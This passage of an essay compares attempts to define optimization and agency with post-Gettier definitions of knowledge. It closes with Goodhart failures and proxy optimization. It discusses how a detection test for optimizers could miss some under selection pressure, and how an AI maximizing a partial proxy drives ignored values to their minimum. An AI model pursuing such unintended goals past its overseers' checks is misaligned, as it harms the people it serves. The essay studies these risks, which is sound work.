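One reader doubted the counterexample, because someone who only wanted his side to win should have let Shin play. One reply is that Filan doesn't know Shin is there, and the same reader gave an example that shows why such mistakes matter. Alice, who loves paintings, has lived her whole life in a room with a button. She has overwhelming evidence that the button creates paintings, but it destroys them. A definition based only on what she brings about implies that her goal is to destroy paintings. To avoid this, we have to consider what the button would do across the range of situations she might be in, and decide how probable each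 one is. If we use our own probabilities, we will misjudge anyone who has different ones, but to use Alice's, we first have to find them inside her head.

### The ball in the valley

Flint's definition does not require us to separate the optimizer from what it optimizes. In *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), an optimizing system is a whole physical system, such as a building site together with its builders. It has three parts:

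- a target set of configurations, such as those in which the house matches the blueprint;
- a basin of attraction, which is a larger set of configurations from which the system tends to reach the target set; and
- a tendency to reach the target set even if something disturbs the system on the way. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put up another one.

A satellite is not an optimizing system in this sense, because if something nudges it out of its orbit, it has no tendency to return.

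Flint's first example is a short computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it:

x becomes x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If someone changes x from 1.2 to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. But the basin is smaller than Flint thought when he took it to include every number the computer can represent. The program finds the negative root, −1.414, if x is changed to −1. It stops at once if x is changed to 0, because the correction is zero, and the guesses grow without limit if x is changed to 100. This does not refute the definition, since all basins have edges, but it shows that even the definition's inventor can misjudge those edges in a program of a few lines.

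A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way. Flint accepted this and treated optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot programmed to move the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because it can then also cope with a barrier across the slope. The robot is also easier to give a new target than the valley is. A tiny change to the robot's memory might make it take the ball somewhere else, but no tiny change to the valley would do that.

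Flint excluded the capped bottle because the water starts and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A critic called this choice of basin arbitrary. If we shake the bottle, the water settles at the bottom from wherever it was, so the capped bottle is an optimizing system for still water just as the valley is for the ball.

The definition also needs a way to measure how small the target set is. Suppose a box holds 100 gas molecules. However they start, the left half will usually end up with between 40 and 60 of them. Taken as the target set, this range covers 21 of the 101 possible numbers of molecules on the left, which seems fairly small. But it covers about 96 per cent of the ways of assigning each molecule to a half. So whether the gas is an optimizing system depends on which of these we count, and the definition does not specify this.

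Filan thought Flint's definition handled the Go case well, at least against a weaker opponent. But if Filan were trying to lose, Shin would win, so the system of players and board would still tend towards a win. The definition is right about the system because it leaves out what Filan himself is optimizing for, which an inspector would want to know about an AI system.

### Agents that would adapt

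*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, does pick out the agent within a larger system. It defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy (its way of choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The paper states this definition in terms of causal models and gives an algorithm for finding agents from experimental data.

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that turning it on cools the room. An ordinary thermostat would keep turning the heater on as the room got colder, but a person would notice and stop. So the person is an agent and the thermostat is not. The bottle cap and the ball are not agents either, because neither would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. Filan is an agent when he plays Go, because he would play differently if the rules changed and he had a chance to learn them.

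Whether a system adapts to a change can depend on when the change takes place. If the engineers had known from the start that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. So if we include the design process, the thermostat adapts, and so does the bottle cap. Similarly, a trained neural network whose connections no longer change may not adapt to a new situation, but training it there from the beginning would have produced a different policy. Before we can say whether the network is an agent, we have to decide how much of its history to include.

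### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 Yudkowsky revised LessWrong's reference page on *Optimization*. The page now defines optimization as a viewpoint that people take on a process when they can best predict the outcome by supposing that something is steering towards a target. By this definition, the chess program Stockfish is more of an optimizer than a ball rolling down a complicated mountain. If you play against Stockfish, you can predict that it will win much more easily than you can predict its next move. The ball will probably get stuck in a pit, so you can better predict where it ends up by working out each stretch of its path.

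This fits how people talk about chess programs, but it helps less with an unreleased AI system. If we call the system an optimizer because we have predicted its behaviour so far by assuming it has a goal, we still need a reason to expect that assumption to work in new circumstances. That reason presumably has to come from how the system works inside.

The page also lists a post of December 2025 on a theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which relates optimization to information. Let H be the entropy of some part of the world before and after a controller acts on it. Then

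H(before) − H(after) ≤ B + I

Here B is the most that any controller could reduce the entropy without observing the initial state, and I is the mutual information between the controller and that state. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a device can only flip it or leave it alone. Without observing the switch, the device cannot make its final position more predictable, so B is zero. To ensure that the switch ends up on, the device needs one bit of information about the switch's initial position. A device that can push the switch to "on" from either position needs no information, because for that device B is one bit.

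This suggests counting only the reduction beyond B as optimization. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, still lists the bottle cap as a problem for definitions based on shrinking the set of future states. The new rule would exclude both the cap and the valley, because they work without any information about where the water or the ball is. But calculating B requires listing the actions available to the controller, and it is not obvious what those are for a liver or a neural network.

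None of these proposals has settled the question. When someone asked on LessWrong *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, the answer was that this is still an open research question. The rough criterion given was close to Flint's, that something is more of an optimizer the more reliably it reaches a target from any starting point and despite any obstacle.

### How does this compare with knowledge?

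Here is what the main definitions imply about three of the cases.

| | Bits, if no simpler description | Better than without it | Tends to a target set | Would adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Yes | No, if the water starts inside | Only if we include its design |
| Ball in a valley | No | The valley optimizes | Yes | No |
| Go player with a master behind him | Yes | No | The whole system does | Yes |

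Definitions of optimization and agency have been tested much less than definitions of knowledge were after Gettier. Shope counted almost a hundred examples in the first two decades after Gettier's paper. In the eighteen years since Yudkowsky proposed his measure of optimization, researchers have discussed perhaps five main definitions and a few dozen cases.

Epistemologists mostly kept true belief and changed the condition they added to it. Filan's readers did something similar when they required an optimizer to be causally upstream or to have senses, but the main proposals each started again with different concepts, from probabilities to dynamical systems to causal models. Starting again avoids an ever longer list of clauses, but it also makes narrowing hard to detect, because a new definition may give up verdicts that an older one got right. For example, Flint's definition counts the ball,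 which Yudkowsky's condition about simpler descriptions had excluded. Researchers have also tended to move on from a definition without refuting or repairing it. Filan had hoped for a definition that would identify an optimizer from its internal workings. He later wrote that he knew of none, and that his bottle cap post had not started a fruitful public conversation.

Work on agency has been more successful than work on knowledge at producing mathematics. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality holds for any controller that fits their assumptions, and the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* can give a detectably wrong answer. But the inequality dates from 2000 and does not depend on anyone's definition of an optimizer. A proof that two of the columns in the table agree on some important class of systems would be better evidence of convergence. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) asks whether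 optimization might turn out to be universal, as information did, with one scale that works in every context. The measures it reviews start from a default distribution, which represents what would happen without the agent's action, so their results still depend on a choice like the one about Alice's button.

### Should the definition start from the risk?

In 2021 Adam Shimi, who was trying to clarify what "goal-directed" means, looked for the property of goal-directed systems that arguments about AI risk rely on, hoping to use it as the definition. Some of these arguments conclude that a goal-directed system would try to improve itself, because it could then achieve its goal better. He found only that goal-directed systems do things that help them reach their goals, which was the idea he had been trying to define. He therefore proposed to define goal-directedness from people's intuitions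 first, and then test the definition against the arguments.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that there was no reason to expect a formal definition of agency, any more than of tables, democracy or knowledge. He preferred to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits and find out which of them matter. He proposed assuming that some possible AI systems are dangerous in a way that seems to involve agency, then asking what kinds of thinking those systems share, such as making long-term plans. Researchers would then look for traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the systems' usefulness, and try to train systems without them.

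Shimi largely agreed, and gave up his distinction between working forwards and backwards. He still thought it more efficient to find a core concept and then adapt it to AI safety. He took Halpern's work on causation as a model, quoting Livengood, who admired how Halpern adjusts a core idea to suit the problem at hand, though Livengood's own election example had counted against Halpern's early definitions. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, worried that testing definitions against intuitions might rule out some that would work well in the arguments about risk. Shimi agreed that intuitions should guide the search but not determine its outcome.

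Ngo's approach seems better suited to the bottle cap case. No argument about risk depends on whether a cap is an optimizer, so a definition that gets the cap wrong may still be good enough. But his approach may not avoid the need for a definition. To find out whether long-term planning makes systems dangerous, researchers have to recognize it in a neural network, and "planning" may be as hard to define as "agency".

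### Is anyone confused about agency?

People associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that started much of this work, often argue that AI development should wait because "we are confused about agency". *We are confused about agency*, an essay by someone working in the same field, objects that the phrase has become a sign of group membership. Its author is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong description, because being confused would mean lacking even the concepts to discuss agency, and economics, decision theory, statistics and learning theory already supply many of them.

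The essay compares agency to life. Biologists have general principles, such as natural selection, but they also study many mechanisms and don't expect one elegant theory to cover everything. On this view, researchers should likewise work on particular problems, such as how one system can reliably allow another to correct it. The author grants that people may well be confused about those problems.

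One commenter replied that the main existing theory, on which an agent maximizes expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a better theory can be found, as one was for space and time by Einstein. The author saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and thought AI safety was more like landing on the moon than like discovering relativity. Another commenter answered that AI safety had only reached the stage of the rocket equation, which came decades before anyone could build a moon rocket. A third accepted the comparison with life but thought it counted against the essay, because biologists before Darwin also knew many facts and had useful concepts without realizing what they were missing.

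This last reply is the strongest, because researchers may be unable to tell whether their field lacks an important concept. But biologists made their discoveries without settling the definition of life, and they still disagree about whether viruses are alive. So even if researchers are confused about agency, a definition may not be what they need most.

### The three readings, applied to agency

If the trouble with knowledge was that the concept cannot be analyzed, as Williamson thinks, the same may be true of agency. The record so far is weak evidence for this. With the same invented figures as for knowledge, the chance that five attempts would all miss a short analysis, if there is one, is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. After five failures,

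P(short analysis) = 0.77 / (0.77 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.28

The probability has fallen only from 33 to 28 per cent. Anyone much more pessimistic must be relying on other evidence, such as the history of other concepts.

Perhaps the intuitions are at fault instead. People agree less about these cases than surveys have found they do about Gettier's own type of case, and the verdicts come mostly from a few people on one forum. They agree about the bottle cap, but Flint and Yudkowsky treat rolling balls differently, and one of Filan's readers argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who think of things as human. Because "optimizing system" is a technical term, Flint can define it to include the ball, but he can't make optimizing systems dangerous by definition, and a definition that includes balls and trees gives us little reason to think they are.

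The remaining possibility is that agency is the wrong target. *Agency is not a natural kind* argues that the word is a useful summary of other facts about how a system makes decisions, and may mislead us when we apply it to AI systems. It traces the problem to the idea that a real agent maximizes utility, and that humans and other actual agents are imperfect copies. The usual argument for this idea is that anyone who doesn't maximize utility will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose you have no preference between being a lawyer and being a writer, whether a good or a bad one, but would rather be a good writer than a bad one. You might swap a career as a good writer for one as a lawyer, then swap that for one as a bad writer. But you can avoid this without ranking the two professions, by refusing any swap that is not a clear improvement.

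A commenter replied that this argument is about rationality, and that agency does not depend on maximizing utility. Another commenter thought that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any animal that can sense, move and handle things. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, question the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, examining an AI system by itself may not be enough to show how much agency it has, because some of that agency may depend on the people and institutions around it.

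Kornblith's question about knowledge, whether there is one kind of thing to find, also applies to agency. It matters to alignment researchers because "agent" is a useful category only if certain traits tend to occur together, such as making long-term plans, pursuing the same goal in unfamiliar situations and resisting interference. If they do, finding one of these traits in an AI system is a reason to expect the others. Otherwise, researchers have to test for each trait separately, and they learn nothing more by deciding whether the system is an agent.

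## Does "success through ability, not luck" define knowledge or optimization?

A definition of optimization could exclude the bottle cap by requiring that an optimizer achieve its results through its own ability. Ernest Sosa defined knowledge using the same idea. His definition belongs to virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain knowledge by a person's intellectual abilities or virtues, such as good eyesight or careful reasoning.

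Sosa starts with an archer. Her shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if she shoots skilfully, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back. The archer shot skilfully and hit the target, but she hit it because of the second gust.

Similarly, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the person forms it skilfully, and apt if it is true because she forms it skilfully. Sosa says that knowledge is apt belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the two gusts to explain Gettier's case of the Ford. The misleading evidence about Jones's car is like the first gust, and Brown's presence in Barcelona is like the second.

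The account is also meant to explain why knowledge is worth more than true belief. A cup of coffee from a reliable machine is no better than an identical cup from an unreliable one, so it is hard to see how a reliable source could make a true belief more valuable. But people value a skilful hit more than a lucky one. In *Apt performance and epistemic value*, Pritchard (2009) calls the skilful hit an achievement and the lucky one a mere success.

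An apt belief is true because of the believer's skill, so no false belief can be apt. Zagzebski's procedure starts from a false belief and therefore does not apply. But Smith's belief is true, so guaranteeing truth is not enough to exclude him. Sosa's condition excludes him only if his skill is not why his belief is true, and that depends on what "because" means.

### What does "because" mean?

On this view, a person's skill must explain why her belief is true, not just why she has it. Turri, in *Manifest Failure*, gives the example of a carpenter whose skill explains why a house exists but not why it is now abandoned. Mary's good eyesight explains why she believes that her husband is in the living room. It is less clear whether her eyesight also helps explain why the belief is true, though several philosophers think it does.

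John Greco (not the Daniel Greco who reviewed Williamson's book) tried to make the relation more exact. On his account, you believe the truth because of your abilities if they are an important and necessary part of what caused your true belief, and nothing else stands out more in the explanation. Unusual events tend to stand out, and in Mary's case the unexpected brother and the husband in the corner stand out more than her eyesight.

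Greene, in *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?*, argues that what stands out is a poor guide to what is due to luck. An expert poker player reads her opponent well and calls his bet with two cards to come. She will lose only if the king of spades appears and no ace does, so she has more than a 95 per cent chance of winning. The king comes first, which cuts her chance to 7 per cent, and then an ace saves her. The ace looks like the second gust, but nobody would have been alarmed if it had come first or if the dealer had turned over both cards together. Calling was also a good decision partly because she would win if both cards came. Greene concludes that she won through skill.

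On Greene's own account, it matters whether the person allowed for what actually happened. Suppose an archer shoots down a tunnel past two fans that blow in opposite directions, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming on. A straight shot hits if neither fan comes on or both do:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the archer reasons this way and both fans come on, he still hits through skill. Mary did not allow for a brother in the chair and a husband in the corner. This account seems right about poker, but considering a possibility can't be enough for knowledge. Mary would not gain knowledge by reflecting that her husband might be in the corner if the man in the chair were someone else. Greene leaves room for a stricter version, in which the possibility must be likely enough to play an appropriate role in her reasoning, but does not say how likely it must be.

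Turri has an example that is harder to answer. Watson is inspecting a murder scene that misleadingly suggests the killer has a limp. Holmes has already worked out that the killer is Dr Hubble, who walks normally. Impressed by Watson's competence, Holmes decides to make sure Watson gets it right, so he kicks Hubble hard enough to give him a permanent limp. Watson then concludes that the killer has a limp. His belief is true because he was competent, but he does not know that the killer has a limp.

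Turri therefore requires the truth of the belief to manifest the person's competence. If a glass falls and breaks, the breaking manifests its fragility. If someone catches the glass because it is fragile, it stays whole because of its fragility, but staying whole does not manifest fragility. Similarly, Watson's belief is true because of his competence, but its truth does not manifest that competence.

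This condition also allows some knowledge that Clark's requirement of true grounds excluded. Hans counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. There are only 52, because one man changed seats and Hans counted him twice. Hans still knows that he has enough handouts, and his competence at counting seems to explain why he is right.

Hetherington (2012) objects that requiring manifestation amounts to requiring infallibility, and so fails to address Gettier's challenge, which assumed that justification is fallible. But an archer who misses one shot in five can still hit the target through skill with the other four, and each of those hits manifests a fallible ability. A more serious limitation is that Turri relies on people's ability to recognize manifestation in examples. This isn't circular, since we can recognize manifestation in a broken glass without thinking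 about knowledge, but it gives little help when people disagree about an example.

### Asking a stranger for directions

Jennifer Lackey objects that people often know things mainly through someone else's ability. In Turri's version of her case, Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city extremely well and tells him the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes her, and so he knows where it is.

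Morris is right about where the tower is mostly because of the stranger. If knowledge requires his own abilities to be the most prominent part of the explanation, he doesn't know where the tower is. If they only have to be an important part, he does, but then it is hard to deny that Mary knows her husband is in the room.

Greco replied that several people can share the credit for a success. An ice hockey player who taps in the puck after a teammate's brilliant play still deserves credit for the goal, though his teammate did far more. On this view, a person deserves credit if their abilities are "appropriately involved" in the success. Turri finds this plausible about Morris but points out that Greco must then explain why Mary's abilities are not appropriately involved.

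In Pritchard's less favourable comparison, an expert stands behind a novice archer, steadies her arms, helps her aim and guides her hand, and the arrow hits the target. We would not call the hit her achievement. Sosa holds that the truth of what we learn from others can come from a social competence that belongs only partly to the learner.

Sosa's reply distinguishes Morris from Mary. Morris is right because the stranger knows the city and Morris can understand and judge what people tell him. Nobody's competence, alone or combined with anyone else's, explains why Mary's belief is true. But if most of the competence can belong to someone else, knowledge need not be much of an achievement by the person who has it. Sosa would then lose part of his explanation of why knowledge is valuable.

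### A separate condition against luck

Fake barns pose a different problem, because nothing interferes between Henry's ability and his success. Pritchard describes an archer in the same position. She picks one of many targets at random and hits it. Unknown to her, all the other targets have force fields that repel arrows. She could easily have failed, but her hit is as much an achievement as it would have been on an ordinary range.

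If Henry's true belief is likewise an achievement, it is apt, and on Sosa's account he knows that he is looking at a barn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three replies. The first is that Henry can't recognize barns in that district. The second is that he can, but his belief is true more because of luck. Either reply seems to imply that the archer didn't hit her target through skill, which is hard to believe. The third, Sosa's own, is that Henry knows but lacks a higher kind of knowledge, which requires a person to believe aptly that her belief is apt. Pritchard thought this position was uncomfortable, but it looks less so given the surveys in which most people said that someone like Henry knows.

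In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) argues that knowledge requires both that the person is not right by luck and that she is right because of her ability, and that neither condition guarantees the other. He therefore defines knowledge roughly as safe true belief produced by the person's reliable cognitive ability. Because safety already excludes Smith, Mary and Henry, the ability condition can be weak enough to include Morris.

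Safety also explains a puzzle about lotteries. Someone who believes her ticket has lost just because the odds were long does not seem to know it. She does seem to know it if she reads the result in a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint may be more likely than a win. Pritchard's explanation is that her ticket would have won if very little had been different, whereas a misprint would have required a larger change. A belief can therefore be very probable without being safe.

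Pritchard added the ability condition partly because of Temp, whose hidden helper adjusts the heating to match a broken thermometer. But Temp's belief is safe, and since he reads the thermometer correctly, his ability produced it in a weak sense. Broncano-Berrocal (2014) argues in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology* that Pritchard's account fails to secure the right direction of fit, in which the belief fits the facts and not the reverse. A stronger ability condition could exclude Temp, but it might exclude Morris as well. Pritchard (2018) writes that a person's safe success must stand in "the appropriate explanatory relationship" to her ability, which sounds much like the "because" condition he had hoped to avoid.

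### Which of these does a test by disturbance detect?

The same distinctions apply to machines. A system may reach a target once by luck, reach it from many starting points, or reach it because of a capacity of its own.

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station that covers 2 per cent of the floor of a room. One robot has a camera and steers towards the station. Another is blind and wanders about, and its motor is too weak to climb a slope. We also have a box on wheels with no motor at all. In one room the floor is flat. In the other it is shaped like a bowl, with the station at the bottom. A tester moves each device to 100 random places and counts how often it ends up at the station. These are invented results:

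| | Flat floor | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Box on wheels | 2 | 90 |
| Blind robot | 2 | 90 |
| Steering robot | 90 | 98 |

A tester who sees only the steering robot on the flat floor and the blind robot in the bowl will see each succeed 90 times out of 100. The tester can rule out a single stroke of luck for either robot, but can't tell from these results that the blind robot succeeds only because the floor corrects it, and that a box would do just as well.

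A robot can also fail the test despite having the ability. Suppose the steering robot crosses a flat floor full of holes that its camera can't detect and happens to miss them all. It steered itself to the station, just as the archer hit her target through skill, but a small push would probably have sent it into a hole.

| Believer | Robot | Succeeds through its own ability? | Succeeds despite disturbances? |
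|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | The blind robot happens to stop at the station on the flat floor | No | No |
| Temp | The blind robot in the bowl | No | Yes |
| Henry | The steering robot among the holes | Yes | No |

So a test by disturbance detects robust success, whatever its source. Flint's definition does too, since it counts the blind robot and the bowl together as an optimizing system, which correctly describes the whole. Pritchard's safety condition is also about robustness, so he needed another condition for ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* notes that some philosophers instead define luck by the person's lack of control. By that standard, the blind robot in the bowl is lucky however often it reaches the station.

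To find out whether a robot succeeds through its own ability, the tester has to change something else. She can move the robot to the flat floor, where the blind robot's score falls from 90 to 2, or cover the steering robot's camera, which should reduce its score on the flat floor to about 2 as well. This matters to anyone who tests an AI system in one setting and uses it in another, because success that depended on the first setting may not carry over.

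But no ability works in all surroundings. The steering robot, for instance, needs light. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, explains that Sosa's later account of a complete competence has three parts: the innermost ability, the person's overall condition, and the right situation. A driver must be skilled, awake, and on a road that isn't icy. But if any situation can count as the right one, the blind robot is fully competent whenever it is in a bowl. We have to decide what help from the surroundings a competence may rely on, and we can't settle that from Sosa's archer example.

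Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies Sosa's terms to a language model. The model recommended changes to make computer programs run faster and explained why they should work. Its explanations matched the measurements 41 per cent of the time, while its recommendations succeeded about 72 per cent of the time. Chacón Sartori concludes that the successes were accurate but not apt. This doesn't follow, because a skilled craftsman can also be wrong about why his technique works. The paper suggests that the recommendations worked because the model had learned sound rules of thumb in training. If so, the model succeeded through an ability that it described wrongly. Comparing its recommendations with randomly chosen changes, on unfamiliar programs, would be a better test of whether it had such an ability.

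### Degrees and aims

Philosophers usually treat knowledge as all or nothing, so they need to decide how much of a success must come from the person's ability. Sosa describes an achievement as attaining an end "sufficiently through competence" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Epistemic Explanations*). Optimization comes in degrees, so an engineer can report how much each part contributes without choosing a threshold.

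Even so, the contributions may have no unique values. The steering robot in the bowl succeeds 98 times out of 100, while a box on a flat floor succeeds twice. If we add steering first and then the slope, the score rises from 2 to 90 to 98, so steering contributes 88 successes and the slope 8. Adding the slope first gives the same scores, but then the slope contributes 88 and steering 8. We could average the two orders and credit each with 48, but the choice to average would be a convention. The same problem arises in deciding exactly how much of the credit belongs to Morris.

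An agent can also succeed through an ability that is too weak to be robust. Dixon (2020) explains that Turri counts a child's first step as an achievement, even though most of the child's attempts fail. Likewise, a poor chess player who wins one game in ten may win that game by playing well. A test that checks only for a high success rate would miss this ability, although it could matter if the player had thousands of chances.

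A more serious problem with the parallel is that an optimizing system need not believe anything or try to do anything. A belief is successful if it is true, and an archer is trying to hit the target. But reaching the station counts as success for the blind robot only because the tester chose the station as the target. Sosa explains what it takes for an attempt to succeed through ability, but he assumes that there is an attempt and that we know its aim. Alignment researchers often want a definition of optimization because they don't know what a system is aimed at.

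Flint's definition picks out a target without assuming that anything is trying to reach it. We could also require some part of the system to have a capacity that explains why the system tends to reach the target. This would distinguish the steering robot from the box. But the slope of the bowl also explains why things in it end up at the station, and if a glass's fragility is a capacity, so is the bowl's slope. To exclude the bowl, we would still have to say what kind of capacity an optimizer needs.

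## Do failures on contrived cases matter when something searches for them?

A definition of optimization that gets the bowl wrong may still be right about nearly every system anyone builds. Whether its few errors matter depends on how people come across the cases. Suppose a definition is wrong about 1 case in 10,000. Someone who applies it to ten cases picked at random has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting an error:

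1 − 0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Among 100,000 random cases there will be about ten errors, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.9999)^100,000 ≈ 0.99995

So a search through 100,000 cases that favours the errors will almost surely end on one. Suppose a company trains 100,000 versions of a program, rejects every version that a test classifies as an optimizer, and keeps whichever of the rest does its job best. If the test misses about ten optimizers, and optimizers do the job better than anything else, the company will almost certainly keep one of them. If those ten did the job no better than the other versions, the company would very rarely keep one, so the size of the search is not enough by itself to cause the failure.

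Philosophers have found many rare errors because they look for counterexamples. The company is looking only for good performance, but it also gets the error because the two occur together.

### Why Wentworth wants True Names

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* tells a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and heavy lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. Number and weight are reasonable measures of a factory's output until its rewards depend on them. This is an example of Goodhart's law. In a Goodhart failure, a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary conditions stops tracking it once something optimizes the measure.

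Wentworth expects the same from a simple training method that rewards an AI system for plans people label good. People will sometimes label a bad plan good, so training also rewards plans that only look good. Even if the labels were perfect, the system might learn a goal that agrees with them during training but not elsewhere.

A True Name, a mathematical formulation that is immune to Goodhart failures, could help with both problems. Developers could use the True Name of human values to train a system on what people want instead of what looks good to them. They could also use the True Names of "optimizer" and "goal" to inspect a trained system for unintended goals.

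Wentworth grants that people have solved such problems without True Names. Competition and reputation gave customers good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. But people also got markets and codes badly wrong, and he worries that a failure with powerful AI would look fine until it was too late to correct. His argument depends heavily on that worry, because where people can see a failure and try again, as they could with nails, a rough definition and some patience may be enough.

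### Zero correlation and zero information

His example of a True Name is mutual information, the measure that Flint tried as a definition of knowledge. Engineers are building a device and don't want its stray radio signal to reveal anything about the signals inside. They might require the two to have zero correlation. But let the inner signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the stray signal be Y = X². The correlation is zero if the following difference is zero, where E stands for the average:

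E(XY) − E(X)E(Y) = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0

Yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that X is 0, and one who receives a 1 knows that it isn't. The stray signal raises her chance of guessing X correctly from one third to two thirds. Since X determines Y, the mutual information is just the entropy of Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) = (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.92 bits

If the mutual information were zero, every value of X would be as probable after she received Y as before, so no calculation with Y could help her. Zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship between the signals, whereas zero mutual information rules out any relationship, much as Martin-Löf's definition of randomness covers every test an algorithm can run. But mutual information was a poor measure of knowledge, so a True Name for one purpose may not be one for another.

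One reader objected that no physical device leaks exactly zero information, and that nobody could confirm it if a device did. For example, two fair coins tossed three times each could both land heads, heads, tails. An estimate from those tosses alone would put their mutual information at 0.92 bits, even though the coins are independent.

Wentworth replied that Goodhart failures come from measures that generalize badly, not slightly inaccurate ones. A small leak can indeed be harmless if engineers know how small it is. If each use of a 128-bit key leaks at most 0.001 bits, with independent noise every time, a thousand uses leak at most one bit in total.

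The reader answered that a finite sample cannot establish even an approximate limit. Wentworth responded that engineers do not have to measure an arbitrary device, because they can design one whose leak must be small. Similarly, programmers can write programs that they know will stop, although no method can be used to determine this for every program. This argument is convincing for radio shielding but less so for a neural network, whose internal workings come from training rather than design. Another reader pointed out that an exact definition does not show engineers what they have overlooked. They could prove that the radio signal leaks nothing and still miss a leak through the device's vibrations.

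### How much can a small error cost?

Wentworth supported his reply with a short proof. Let u(s) be the true value of an option s, and let v(s) be a proxy for that value. Assume that u(s) and v(s) differ by at most e for every option. Let a be the option with the highest u, and let b be the option with the highest v.

1. v(b) ≥ v(a), because b has the highest proxy score.
2. u(b) ≥ v(b) − e, because the proxy overrates b by at most e.
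3. v(a) ≥ u(a) − e, because the proxy underrates a by at most e.
4. Therefore u(b) ≥ u(a) − 2e.

If the proxy is always within 3 points of the true value on a 100-point scale, someone who picks the option with the highest proxy score ends up at most 6 points below the best option, however many options there are.

A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose there are 10,000 options, each worth between 0 and 100 points, and a proxy rates all of them correctly except one worthless option, which it rates at 1,000. Its average error is only 0.1 points, but anyone who maximizes it will choose the worthless option.

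A yes-or-no definition cannot be slightly wrong about a case in this sense, but some of its errors may matter very little. If none of its errors matter much, a search cannot do much harm by finding them, even if there are many, so one rare error with serious consequences is more dangerous than many minor ones.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a more pessimistic argument, often called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong measure of value may be correlated with true value among familiar options, but an extreme search covers a much larger range of options, where the correlation fails. The option with the highest score there may be no better than one picked at random. Carlsmith says the argument is not conclusive and its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation would fail.

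He also quotes a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander. Two railway lines in the San Francisco area share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take either. Beyond West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and the other to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. The 2e bound applies to measures that stay close along the whole route. Most rival definitions of knowledge are close only on the shared track, because they agree about ordinary beliefs but disagree about Henry and Temp.

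### When a proxy leaves something out

Many proxies are wrong because they ignore something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a machine that maximizes such a proxy with limited resources. In their example, the designers of a website care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the resource limit keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers tell the machine to maximize only revenue and engagement quality.

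With an invented starting point, and assuming that nothing can fall below zero, it might go like this:

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine does some good at first and then undoes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles, everything the proxy ignores ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise revenue.

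They also gave a condition under which the true value eventually falls below any given level, provided that some attribute the proxy ignores can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition is that among feasible states whose true value is at least a given amount, no attribute can rise or fall without limit.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, the true value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and resources require that

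2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A machine that maximizes only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, so the true value is about 4.25. That is a loss if x and y both started at 3, but a small gain if they both started at 2. The condition is met in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether the machine will make things worse. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a minimum, and proxies can fail on those measures too.

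The true value depends heavily on how far the ignored feature can fall. If beauty could fall to −100, the machine would lower it that far to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the true value would be about −96.

Neth suggests a different condition, which is that some feature the proxy ignores is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This condition is more relevant to deciding whether to use a proxy, but it assumes much of the answer. The ignored features will end at their minimum anyway, so the condition amounts to little more than assuming that people would be worse off there, and they have to find that out some other way.

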